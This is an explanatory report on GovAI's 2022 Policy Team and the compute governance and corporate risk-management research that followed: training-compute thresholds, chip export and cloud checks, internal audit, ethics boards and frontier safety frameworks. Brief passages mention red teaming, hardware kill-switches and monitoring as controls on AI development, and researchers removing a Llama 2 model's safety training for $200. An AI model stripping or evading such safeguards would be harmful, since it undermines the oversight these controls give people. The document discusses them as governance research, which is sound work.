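# The GovAI Policy Team's 2022 focus areas and the policy work that followed

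## What the 2022 post announced and what became of the team

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a non-profit research organisation with offices in London and Washington, DC. It studies AI governance, meaning the laws, treaties, public bodies and company rules that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. On 1 August 2022 GovAI announced that it was setting up a Policy Team, which would start with compute governance, corporate governance and AI regulation. Markus Anderljung, who wrote the announcement and led the team, called these focus areas "bets".

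OpenAI released ChatGPT four months later. By the end of 2023, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024), Britain had hosted the first global AI Safety Summit, the United States had issued a long executive order on AI, and the European Union was preparing to pass its AI Act. Governments had taken up much the same subjects that a handful of researchers had chosen earlier. The researchers may have influenced some of this work, but governments can also take up a subject for reasons that have nothing to do with a think tank. Telling the two apart requires knowing what GovAI set out to do.

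### From Yale and Oxford to independence

GovAI traces its origins to a research group that the political scientist Allan Dafoe founded at Yale University in 2016. In 2018, the group became a research centre within Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied long-term risks to humanity.

That arrangement ended because DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, offered Dafoe a senior post in 2021. GovAI explained at the time that Oxford would not let him hold both posts, and that the centre's status at the university depended on his doing so. GovAI chose to become an independent non-profit, partly to reduce its administrative work. Most of its members already worked outside Oxford.

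A reader of that news objected that an organisation co-led by a DeepMind employee would have a severe conflict of interest whenever it dealt with the regulation of AI companies. GovAI answered that people with a clear conflict would recuse themselves, and that it aimed for a board without an industry majority. When GovAI relaunched in October 2021, Dafoe held the advisory title of President and Ben Garfinkel ran the organisation as Acting Director. The objection still applied in part, since the 2022 announcement named AI labs among the main audiences for the team's advice.

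Most of GovAI's funding came from philanthropists close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations and careers to where they do the most good. According to *Centre for the Governance of AI*, a reference entry on the movement's discussion site, EA Forum, by July 2022 GovAI had received nearly $3 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy, a little more than $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and a little more than $170,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. The Policy Team grew out of a plan in GovAI's review of 2021 to do more policy development and help bridge the gap between research and policy (GovAI, 2022).

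### The gap and the three focus areas

Anderljung's case for the team was that the field needed more rigorous work on what influential actors, such as governments and AI labs, should do over the next few years to prepare the world for advanced AI. GovAI offered no survey of the field to support this claim, but its own record is consistent with it. Its 2021 publications include a history of early attempts to put nuclear weapons under international control, studies of how states build reputations in a crisis, and papers on economic growth under advanced AI. There was some policy work too, notably a guide to the legal tools that the US government could use on AI. Still, a GovAI representative replying to the conflict-of-interest objection in 2021 described most of the organisation's work to date as "fairly foundational". Little of it would have helped a government official decide what to do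 within the next year.

The first focus area was compute governance. "Compute" is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models, along with the chips and data centres that supply it. Anderljung asked whether compute was a particularly useful "governance node", meaning a point in the making of AI at which a government can intervene, and if so, how it could serve the aims of AI governance. He suggested that authorities might use compute to monitor what AI systems can do, to restrict access to some capabilities, or to identify high-risk systems for close scrutiny.

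Under corporate governance, he asked what measures "frontier labs" should adopt. (A frontier lab, or frontier developer, is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models of its day.) He also asked what such companies could learn about managing risk from other industries, how a board of directors could best oversee managers, and how a company should design an ethics board. These questions concern who inside a company can find out about a danger and has the authority to stop it, and they can be answered without any new law.

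On AI regulation, Anderljung asked which present-day rules would most help manage risks from advanced systems, many of which did not yet exist. One question was whether regulation should target foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted by others to many tasks. EU law now uses the related term "general-purpose AI model". The question is difficult because a rule about a particular use, such as sorting job applications, most naturally applies to whoever uses the system that way, while a rule about the model itself would apply to the company that trained it, before anyone knows all the uses. Anderljung also asked what features regulation should require of AI systems, and how to make regulators more adaptive and more expert.

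The announcement does not use the phrase "frontier AI regulation", which GovAI's researchers later adopted. The phrase is narrower than "AI regulation" because frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and in policy writing usually those that might pose severe risks to public safety. A hospital's scheduling software, for example, falls under AI regulation but is not frontier AI.

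### Six approaches and a division of labour

Anderljung listed six ways the team would try to develop policy, each with an example. Two start from the future. The team could take a desirable outcome and reason backwards to recommendations ("back-chaining"), such as by asking how to raise the chance of effective international treaties on AI. Or it could imagine a particular event, such as a US government investment in AI on the scale of the Apollo Program, and work out how to prepare for it today.

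Another approach was to articulate and evaluate intermediate goals, such as having outside experts scrutinise the world's most powerful models without causing the capabilities to spread. This example shows why such goals need evaluating, since giving experts more access creates more ways for something to leak. The team might also start with a specific lever and ask what could and should be done with it. The post's three focus areas were examples of this approach, which was one of six.

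The last two approaches were to evaluate existing recommendations, such as increasing high-skilled immigration to the United States and Britain, and to give decision-makers concrete advice, for example on the design of the National AI Research Resource, a US plan to supply researchers with computing power and data. GovAI had already worked on both topics. In 2021 it published a survey of 524 AI researchers about their immigration preferences, and in April 2022 it argued that the research resource should also offer structured access to models.

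Back-chaining is the least familiar of the six, and Anderljung gave only its starting point. The rest of the chain could run as follows. A treaty that limits the training of dangerous systems will hold only if each country can check that the others are complying. To check, inspectors need something they can see or count. Chips seem suitable, because training a very large model takes thousands of specialised ones in buildings that use a lot of electricity, while software is easy to copy and hide. But inspectors would need records of who owns the chips and which large jobs they run, and companies may not keep or share such records until a government asks. A modest step for today would therefore be to draft a reporting rule for large data centres, or to fund research on how to verify a training run without exposing a company's secrets.

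Every link in this chain is open to doubt. States may never want the treaty, and a training method that needed few chips would break a middle link. That is a reason to favour steps that would be worth taking even if the chain failed. A reporting rule might be one, since a government could use it to learn what is happening in its own country.

GovAI said that the team would focus primarily on developing policy "from a long-run perspective", spend some time on advice and advocacy, and "lean heavily on other actors" for the latter. It had in mind the governments of the United States, Britain and the EU, as well as the labs. This is a sensible division of labour for three researchers, but it makes their influence hard to trace. If a think tank develops an idea and someone else argues for it in Washington or Brussels, the eventual statute will give little indication of where the idea came from,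 and the advocate may have had it independently.

The three were Anderljung, Lennart Heim and Jonas Schuett. Heim specialised in compute governance and Schuett in corporate governance; the announcement named no specialist for AI regulation. Anderljung had been GovAI's Head of Policy since the relaunch and had been seconded to the UK Cabinet Office. Heim had joined through GovAI's three-month fellowship with what GovAI later called "limited experience". The version GovAI posted on the EA Forum mentions hopes of adding two people through its Research Scholar scheme, which offers one-year visiting posts. Anderljung promised to evaluate over time which bets and approaches were most fruitful and to adjust the team's focus accordingly.

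### From a team to workstreams

The Policy Team lasted about two years under that name. Heim left first, to lead a technical governance workstream at RAND, a large American research institute, but remained an adjunct fellow at GovAI. In its farewell, GovAI wrote that his work on compute had "shaped AI policy in both the US and UK". This is an employer's tribute and needs checking against the policies themselves.

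According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the organisation then restructured the Policy Team and adopted a more flexible model based on workstreams. Anderljung became Director of Policy and Research, and his responsibilities extended beyond the old team. The same year GovAI separated from Effective Ventures, the charity that had hosted it legally and financially, and set up its own entities in the United States and Britain. In April 2025 it moved its British office from Oxford to London.

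The table sets the changing research headings beside the growth of the whole organisation.

| Date | Staff | Spending in the year | Research headings |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | 3 on the Policy Team | – | Compute governance; corporate governance; AI regulation |
| End of 2023 | about 20 full-time | $3.9 million | No list of workstreams |
| End of 2024 | 30 full-time | $6.07 million | Risk management; compute governance; frontier AI regulation; agent governance; economics of AI; technical governance; international governance |
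| End of 2025 | 40 full-time | $11.9 million | Risk management; threat modelling; US policy; economics of AI; regulatory design for frontier AI; agent governance |
| November 2026 | about 60 people on the team page | – | Threat modelling; risk management; economics of AI; frontier AI regulation; geopolitics and military applications; military and government adoption; technical governance; frontier research |

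GovAI's spending roughly tripled in two years, but only part of the increase went to policy research. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the size of the research team as 17, up from 11 a year earlier. Much of the rest of the money went to operations, the new London office and training programmes. The report counts 81 three-month fellows in 2025, up from 36 the year before, though Garfinkel's introduction to it gives the 2025 figure as 74. The donor base stayed narrow. In 2024 GovAI was about to secure a commitment from Open Philanthropy, its largest funder, that would cover most of its expenses for two years. The foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was still among the donors in 2025.

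The three core research areas in the 2024 report were still recognisably those of 2022. Compute governance kept its name, AI regulation became frontier AI regulation, and corporate governance became risk management, with more attention to "safety frameworks", the policies developers publish to state which capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards.

A year later, compute no longer had its own heading. GovAI didn't say why, and Heim's departure is an obvious possible explanation, though the heading remained for a time after he moved. Compute was no longer a separate research programme, but people in other programmes still needed to know about it. Under regulatory design, GovAI's researchers forecast how many models would exceed various amounts of training compute by 2028. Under US policy, they compared the cost of a data centre in the United States with one in the United Arab Emirates.

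The newer headings cover questions that the 2022 list barely touched. Threat modelling examines how an AI system might contribute to, say, a biological attack, and how likely that is. Work on the economics of AI deals with jobs and productivity; GovAI had hired its first staff researcher on labour automation in 2023. Agent governance concerns systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision. The US policy heading differs from the others because it names an audience. In 2024 GovAI admitted to spending comparatively less time with American policymakers. By mid-2026 it had six US policy researchers and, according to its *Head of US Policy* job notice, wanted potentially dozens.

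As of late November 2026, GovAI's website sorts its work into eight categories, and US policy is not one of them. Agent governance isn't either, so the lack of a heading is weak evidence that GovAI doesn't work on a subject. The wording under the frontier AI regulation heading is more informative. In 2022, Anderljung asked which regulation would help most with the risks, whereas GovAI now asks about effects on both risks and benefits, and in what ways existing regulation may "need to be amended or removed".

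The team's three founding members have partly dispersed. GovAI's *Team* page for November 2026 lists Heim as an adjunct fellow, still at RAND. Schuett, who now goes by Jonas Freund, led the Risk Management Team in 2025 and is a Senior Research Fellow. GovAI's profile page *Markus Anderljung* still listed Anderljung as Director of Policy and Research in April 2026. By late November he was Principal Researcher, and John Halstead, who had been running threat modelling, was Director of Research.

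## Compute governance: from a research question to legal thresholds

In 2022 GovAI left open whether compute was a particularly useful point at which to govern AI. Its researchers gave their fullest answer in February 2024. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argued that it was, because developers of the most capable models need enormous amounts of compute, and governments can see, count and withhold it more easily than anything else that goes into AI. Only four of the nineteen authors listed GovAI as an affiliation, including Heim and Anderljung. Five worked at OpenAI, including Sastry. According to a note on the first page, no author necessarily agreed with every claim.

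### Four properties of compute

Between 2010 and 2023, the compute used to train notable AI models doubled about every six months, because developers kept finding that larger training runs produced better models. Data and algorithms matter too, so the case for focusing on compute depends largely on whether governments can regulate it more easily. Sastry and colleagues compared all three on four properties.

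The first is detectability. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and by one estimate only about 140 data centres with a capacity above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Datasets and algorithms are harder to detect because they fit on a disk. But most large data centres do mainly ordinary computing, and an outside observer, even with satellite photographs, cannot tell which of them are training AI.

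Compute is also excludable. Whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it, and a chip that is busy with one customer's job can't do another's. By contrast, once someone publishes a dataset or an algorithm, anyone can copy it with almost no effort. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Third, compute is quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. The authors rated data and algorithms as only moderately quantifiable, and human talent as even less so, because the usual measures, such as citation counts, are crude.

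Finally, very few companies can make the chips. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced ones. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors. Data has no comparable bottleneck. The concentration of chip supply is probably the least durable of the four properties, because a country that loses access to the chips has a strong incentive to build its own supply chain.

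### What governments could do with compute, and the dangers

Sastry and colleagues covered two of the 2022 post's goals under "visibility": monitoring capabilities and identifying high-risk systems. Governments could require cloud companies to report very large training runs, or keep an international register of advanced chips, each with its own identifier. With further research, developers might be able to prove how much compute a training run used without revealing their code.

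The post's other goal, restricting access, became two subjects, allocation and enforcement. Allocation means influencing who gets compute, whether by withholding it through export controls or by subsidising it for universities and poorer countries. One of the bolder ideas was a "compute reserve", a public body that would buy most of the leading chips and release them at a pace it thought safe. Enforcement means using hardware to make people follow rules. Manufacturers might build chips that cannot join large clusters or that a regulator can disable remotely. They might also build chips that start a big training run only after several parties have approved it cryptographically, a principle similar to that of the locks on nuclear weapons.

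Cloud companies could report large computing jobs with existing technology, but the authors called hardware enforcement "highly speculative". The authors disagreed among themselves about which measures, if any, were desirable.

Much of the paper is about the risks of governing compute. Monitoring could expose people's private activities or a company's trade secrets, and a government database of major training runs would be an obvious target for spies. Restrictions could slow down a digital economy that accounts for about a tenth of US output. A remote off-switch would be dangerous in the hands of a hacker or an oppressive government, and powerful companies might shape the rules to keep out competitors. The paper therefore recommends that governments leave consumer hardware and small-scale computing alone and revisit the controls periodically. This is sensible, but what counts as "small-scale"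 will change, since a start-up may be able to afford in a few years an amount of compute that only a giant company can afford today.

### Checking who rents the chips

Most AI developers rent the chips they train on, mainly from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require these providers to run "Know Your Customer" checks on anyone developing advanced AI. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compares the idea to the checks banks make to prevent money laundering. Providers would identify and report any customer renting a very large amount of compute. They already record chip use for billing, so they could do this without reading the customer's code or data.

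The October 2023 US executive order on AI contained a narrower version of the idea. It directed the Commerce Department to set up checks on foreign customers who rented enough compute for a training run larger than any then known. Sastry and colleagues estimated that this much compute would cost at least $100 million, so the checks would not have affected university laboratories.

Egan and Heim also commented in 2023 on rented chips and export controls. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company could still use such chips through the cloud. It is hard to know what a customer is doing with rented chips. Sastry and colleagues drew on the comment to suggest that internet traffic might help, because a cluster that serves users needs constant traffic, while one used for training usually reads data stored on site.

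A US rule on remote access that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's "BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access..." (November 2026). Like Egan and Heim, US officials treated the use of a chip as something to regulate separately from its sale. But customer checks are meant to help a government find out about risky AI development by anyone, whereas the rule is aimed at a rival, China. Chinese companies' use of foreign clouds was also common knowledge by 2023, so the resemblance is poor evidence that officials took the idea from GovAI.

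### How a training-compute threshold works

A training-compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a law presumes that a model or its developer should be subject to extra duties. The threshold is usually measured in FLOP, or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and applies to the total over the whole training run.

For a typical language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

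training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it trains on. The 6 arises because, for every token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training program works out how to correct it. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

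6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculated that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its maximum speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At that speed, the example training run would need about 190,000 chips for a week, or 15,000 for three months. It would need more in practice because chips never run at full speed. Developers can do this calculation before training starts, which is one of the main advantages of using training compute as a measure.

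The example is above the European Union's threshold and below California's. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and its duties for such models began to apply in August 2025. California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶ FLOP, along with a revenue test. It has been in force since January 2026, according to "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026). The 2023 US order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, also used 10²⁶ FLOP, but set the threshold at 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

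GovAI's part in this is hard to establish. The US threshold predates the February 2024 paper by four months, so it can't have come from there. But GovAI's researchers were early to suggest such thresholds. When Heim and Koessler reviewed the literature, they cited only four works that had done so, two of them from 2023, and each had Heim or Anderljung as an author. That is consistent with influence, though a list compiled at GovAI might favor work by its own researchers.

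### Is compute a good measure of risk?

The best-known critic is Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI company Cohere. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, called existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Neither the White House nor the EU had explained why it chose its threshold. At the time, no model in use met the US threshold, so the order did not address the harms of existing systems. Researchers also have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, which makes it difficult to decide where to set any threshold.

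Hooker also pointed out that small models often beat much larger ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, with 176 billion. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because thresholds are based on compute, not size, and a smaller model can use more compute. By the formula above, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, while training a 176-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens takes 5.3 × 10²³. But Hooker is right that better data and training methods let developers get more out of the same compute.

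Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misjudged what thresholds are for. They conceded that compute is a "very crude proxy for risk". It correlates with how well a model predicts its training data, which correlates with what the model can do, which correlates with how dangerous it is, and each correlation is imperfect. They argued that a threshold should therefore be a first filter that identifies the few models that deserve a closer look and spares other developers that scrutiny. It shouldn't decide which safeguards a developer must adopt. Tests of a model's abilities are a better guide to risk, but nobody can run them before the model exists. The EU uses a similar filter for online platforms, which face extra duties once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU.

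This answers the charge of crudeness well, but only for models above the threshold. Later tests can clear a harmless model that the filter catches, but a dangerous model below the threshold may not be tested further. Sastry and colleagues gave reasons to worry about this. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10²³ FLOP to train. And researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for $200, using a single chip. Heim and Koessler would leave such cases to other laws, so the filter's effectiveness depends on how well those laws cover them.

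The defence also fails if a threshold becomes the final decision. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) describes an international agreement proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's figure. Developers could not show that a model above that limit was harmless, because they would not be allowed to train it.

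### Compute used after training

Hooker had noted that extra compute can improve a model after training. This problem became much more serious with the arrival of "reasoning" models, which work through a question at length before answering. Developers can get better answers by letting the model work for longer, and the training formula doesn't include any of that "inference compute".

In October 2025, GovAI published an analysis of the problem, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, by Toby Ord of the University of Oxford. Ord (2025) drew on an estimate that ten times more inference compute can help as much as three to ten times more compute in pre-training, the main training run, though the gains often level off after a few tenfold increases. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, well below either threshold, uses 10,000 times more inference compute and performs like a model trained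 with 10²⁷ FLOP. Few people could afford to run such a model for everyday work, but someone seeking help with a chemical or biological weapon might need only a handful of answers.

The shift would also make other forms of compute governance, such as customer checks, data-centre monitoring and export controls, less effective. A big training run benefits from having its chips in one place, but a company can spread inference across many smaller data centres.

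Ord nevertheless advised against abandoning thresholds. Models with a lot of training compute also benefit from inference compute, so the most capable models will probably still exceed the threshold. One possible fix is a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models specially trained to reason at length, but this would make the rule less clear. Ansari found in 2026 that the EU's threshold still took no account of inference. A small model that reasons for a long time can therefore still fall below it. However, the EU asks developers, through its Code of Practice, to allow for inference compute when they later assess a model.

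In 2024, GovAI's Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, because later stages usually added about 1% and, among large models, never more than about 14%. By 2025, however, xAI had used roughly as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training, according to reports that Ord cites. The AI Act recital that explains the EU's threshold also counts later stages such as fine-tuning, which now looks like the better choice.

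### Falling costs and a growing number of models

Even if compute were a perfect measure of risk, a fixed threshold would not mean the same thing for long. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the compute for a 10²⁵ FLOP training run cost about $7 million, and for a 10²⁶ FLOP run about $70 million. Compute per dollar had been doubling roughly every two years, so the first figure would be nearer $3.5 million by mid-2026. As falling costs allow smaller companies to cross the threshold, regulators have a reason to raise it. But algorithms are also improving, so the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year, which is a reason to lower it. Heim and Koessler acknowledged that it isn't obvious which way the threshold should move.

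GovAI later forecast how many models the thresholds would cover. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) assumed that the compute available for AI would grow about fourfold a year. They estimated the share that would go to training and divided it among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets.

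| Models counted | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of the year | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Total above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of the year | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The ranges are wide, and the evidence for them is weaker than it seems. Kumar and Manning checked their method by "predicting" the counts for 2020 to 2023, but they had also used data from those years to build the model. Every real count fell within the predicted range, which shows that the model fits past data but doesn't show that it can forecast. The numbers also don't translate directly into a regulator's caseload, because they include models that companies release only in China and leave out versions that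 other companies have modified.

Even so, the trend is clear, and it supports part of Hooker's case. A threshold that caught about two dozen models at the end of 2024 could catch well over a hundred four years later. Hooker had recommended a threshold that adjusts itself each year, combined with other measures of risk. Tying the threshold to the largest model so far would keep the number of new models to examine at about fifteen a year, according to Kumar and Manning's last row. But a model as dangerous as one that needed scrutiny last year could then escape it this year because a competitor had built something bigger. If the danger depends on what a model can do, rather than on its size relative to other models, regulators would do better to keep the fixed threshold and hire more staff, or to reduce the duties on models that prove harmless.

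## Corporate governance: how AI companies should manage risk

Jonas Schuett, the Policy Team's specialist in corporate governance, thought that AI companies should copy other industries before inventing anything new. Banks had decided long ago who is responsible for a risk and who checks on that person, but as far as outsiders could tell, AI companies mostly hadn't. Anderljung had a tactical reason for working on such ordinary problems. In the interview *Markus Anderljung on the AI policy landscape*, he advised people who want to influence AI labs to look for problems that the companies have now or will soon have.

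### Who answers for a release

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) adapts a risk management framework that most listed companies already use. The framework separates the people who take a risk from the people who check them, and adds auditors who check both. If a company wanted to release a language model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software, for example, a separate group would check the team releasing it, and auditors would review the work of both groups.

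The research lead and product managers make up the "first line", which is responsible for managing the risk. They work out how criminals could misuse the model, train it to refuse some requests, and perhaps offer it only through the company's own servers, so they can cut off anyone who misuses it. The chief technology officer or chief scientist has ultimate responsibility.

The risk management team and the lawyers are the "second line". They help the researchers with things they tend not to know, such as what the law requires, and challenge their work. For example, if the researchers tested the model with only simple attacks, the risk team should ask what a skilled hacker could get out of it.

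Internal audit is the "third line". Its staff examine how the researchers and the risk team reached their conclusions. They might discover that the researchers showed the risk team only selected test results, or hire outside hackers to look for dangers that both groups missed. They report to the board of directors, which makes it harder for an executive who favors the launch to suppress their findings.

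In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors, 75% said their organisation followed the model. But Schuett found no good study of whether it reduces risk, and acknowledged that it had failed to prevent past scandals. Critics say that the first line still has an incentive to put profit before safety, and that several layers of checking create a false sense of security. Schuett answered that the results depend mainly on how a company implements the model. That is plausible, but it makes the model hard to test, because its defenders can blame any failure on poor implementation.

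Borrowing risk management practices from other industries also has limits. The three lines model assigns responsibility for examining a risk but doesn't provide a way to measure it. A bank can use decades of records to estimate how many borrowers will default, but no such records exist for AI-assisted biological attacks. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), most standards for managing AI risk predate general-purpose models and suit systems with a narrow purpose.

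### What a board can know

Outside directors give a company only part of their time and learn about it mostly from the executives they oversee. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposed giving them a source of information that the executives don't control, in the form of a permanent internal audit team that reports directly to the board. The head of that team tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's report on how large the risks are.

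An audit team at an AI company could check whether the people who built a model also interpreted its tests for dangerous capabilities, since those people have a reason to play down a bad result. It could attend meetings to find out whether staff follow the company's safety framework. An engineer worried about a release could also confide in the auditors without revealing sensitive information to the press.

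Schuett admitted that auditors cause delays. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thought an audit might have added weeks or months. But rushing can also be expensive. Google's parent company lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. A more serious problem is that executives often influence auditors informally. Another is that few people know both auditing and AI.

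In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. After protests from staff and the public, Altman returned, and most of the directors behind the dismissal left the board. Two of those who left, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, sit on GovAI's board, so GovAI is not a neutral observer. According to press reports that Schuett cited with caution, the directors felt that Altman had withheld important information from them and lied to them.

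Schuett used the case to show how much a board's lack of information can matter, though he found it difficult to say what internal audit would have changed. It might have given the directors firmer evidence and perhaps a better explanation to offer the staff. But they already had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and they used it. The decision did not last because they lacked enough support inside the company, which an audit team could not have guaranteed.

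Schuett left open how a company should set up such a team. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) addresses that question, including how much technical information auditors need, how often they should report, and whether to employ them or hire an outside firm.

### Ethics boards

In 2019 Google closed an AI ethics council one week after announcing it, because of opposition to some of its members. In 2022 Axon, which makes Tasers, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting its ethics board, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) breaks the design of such a board into five choices.

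| Choice | Main options | Considerations |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | Advise the directors; review releases; help assess risks; review risk management; interpret the company's principles; hear whistleblowers | Other teams may become less careful if they rely on the ethics board |
| Legal structure | A separate body under contract, or a group of employees | A separate body is more independent; employees get information more easily |
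| Membership | Who appoints members, how many, and for how much of their time | Most boards have 10 to 20 members; a bad first choice can sink the board |
| Decisions | Voting rules; binding or advisory decisions | A demanding voting rule can prevent the board from acting |
| Resources | Money, information and outside experts | A company that pays the board directly has a hold over it |

Schuett and colleagues regarded an ethics board as an extra layer of protection that mostly duplicates or supports what other parts of a company do. They thought a board would be more effective if its decisions were binding, but expected most companies to reject this because it would take away some of their power. At the time, the only ethics board that could make binding decisions was Meta's Oversight Board, which has 22 members and $20 million a year. It rules on posts on Facebook and Instagram, not on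 the release of AI models.

### What the experts agreed on

In spring 2023, GovAI asked 92 experts from AI labs, universities and civil society to rate a much longer list of 50 statements about what leading labs should do. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler et al., 2023) reports that 51 of them (55.4%) replied, and that the average rating was 1.39 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

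The experts most strongly supported assessing risks before deployment and testing models for dangerous capabilities, which both scored 1.9. Outside audits of models, restrictions on their use, and "red teaming", in which people try to make a system misbehave, each scored 1.8. Internal audit scored 1.3. The experts gave the least support to labs notifying one another before deploying a powerful model (0.4), avoiding sudden jumps in capability (0.6), and scrutinising one another (0.7).

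About half the respondents (25) worked at AI labs, and on average they agreed with the statements more than respondents from academia and civil society did. That makes it harder for a lab to dismiss the list as the wishes of outsiders. But the respondents answered anonymously and as individuals, so their answers didn't commit their employers to anything. The statements were also abstract, and it is easy to favour outside audits when nobody has said what the auditors may see or whether a bad result would stop a release. Finally, the researchers chose the experts and probably favoured people they knew of.

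The lab employees were less enthusiastic than other respondents about some of the more demanding measures. They gave 1.4 to pausing development when a model shows dangerous capabilities, compared with 1.9 from other respondents, and 0.5 to notifying a government before deployment, compared with 1.5 from academics. The groups were too small for these differences to be statistically significant. Still, they are a reason not to read the high average as a sign that labs would accept outside control.

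### From advice to safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to safety commitments that included publishing a safety framework. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published theirs in 2023. By November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), at least 12 companies had published or announced one. The frameworks tie safeguards to a model's abilities or risks, but they differ in how strict they are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, for instance, that some provide for deleting a model and others only for pausing its development.

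Much of GovAI's later advice to companies concerned these documents. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers how companies should set thresholds. A capability threshold is defined by something a model can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. A risk threshold limits how likely a given level of harm may be. For example, a company might decide that its model must not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point. The paper argues that risk thresholds are sounder in principle, but that risk is too hard to measure reliably. It therefore advises companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then to rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions about a particular model.

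A company also needs to show that its safeguards are good enough. In *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024), Buhl and colleagues at GovAI recommended using safety cases, a method from aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An AI developer might argue that its model is incapable of causing a disaster, that safeguards would prevent one even if the model were capable, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. The first argument is the simplest, but it gets weaker as models improve.

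In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung proposed grading each framework from A to F on seven criteria, so that outsiders could tell good frameworks from bad ones. Even an excellent framework achieves little if the company ignores it. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), Homewood, Williams and colleagues suggested that companies bring in an independent reviewer to check whether they are following their frameworks.

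Homewood and colleagues described three levels of ambition for compliance reviews. In the least ambitious, a big accounting firm looks at documents such as organisation charts, and the company announces only that a review took place, so the public would learn almost nothing. In the most ambitious, accountants and technical experts also examine the company's systems every 12 months, the public gets a summary, and the company delays some actions until it complies in key areas. They acknowledged that this version brings security risks. An insider at Amazon's cloud business once spotted a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to break into data held by the bank Capital One.

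Even a thorough compliance review leaves out whether the framework itself is any good. A company with a weak framework could pass easily.

### How the frameworks score

The most detailed evaluation comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, first published in December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies on 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In the 2026 revision, Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, the Emirati company G42 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%.

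A company that adopted the best practices found among the 12 companies would score 54%. The room for improvement is largest in governance (who makes decisions and who checks them), where the best practices add up to 75% and the median score is 20%. This supports Schuett's original argument, since governance is where companies can most easily copy others. Seven of the 12, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero for internal audit. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. No company had stated both the severity and the probability of harm it would tolerate. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't give an acceptable probability.

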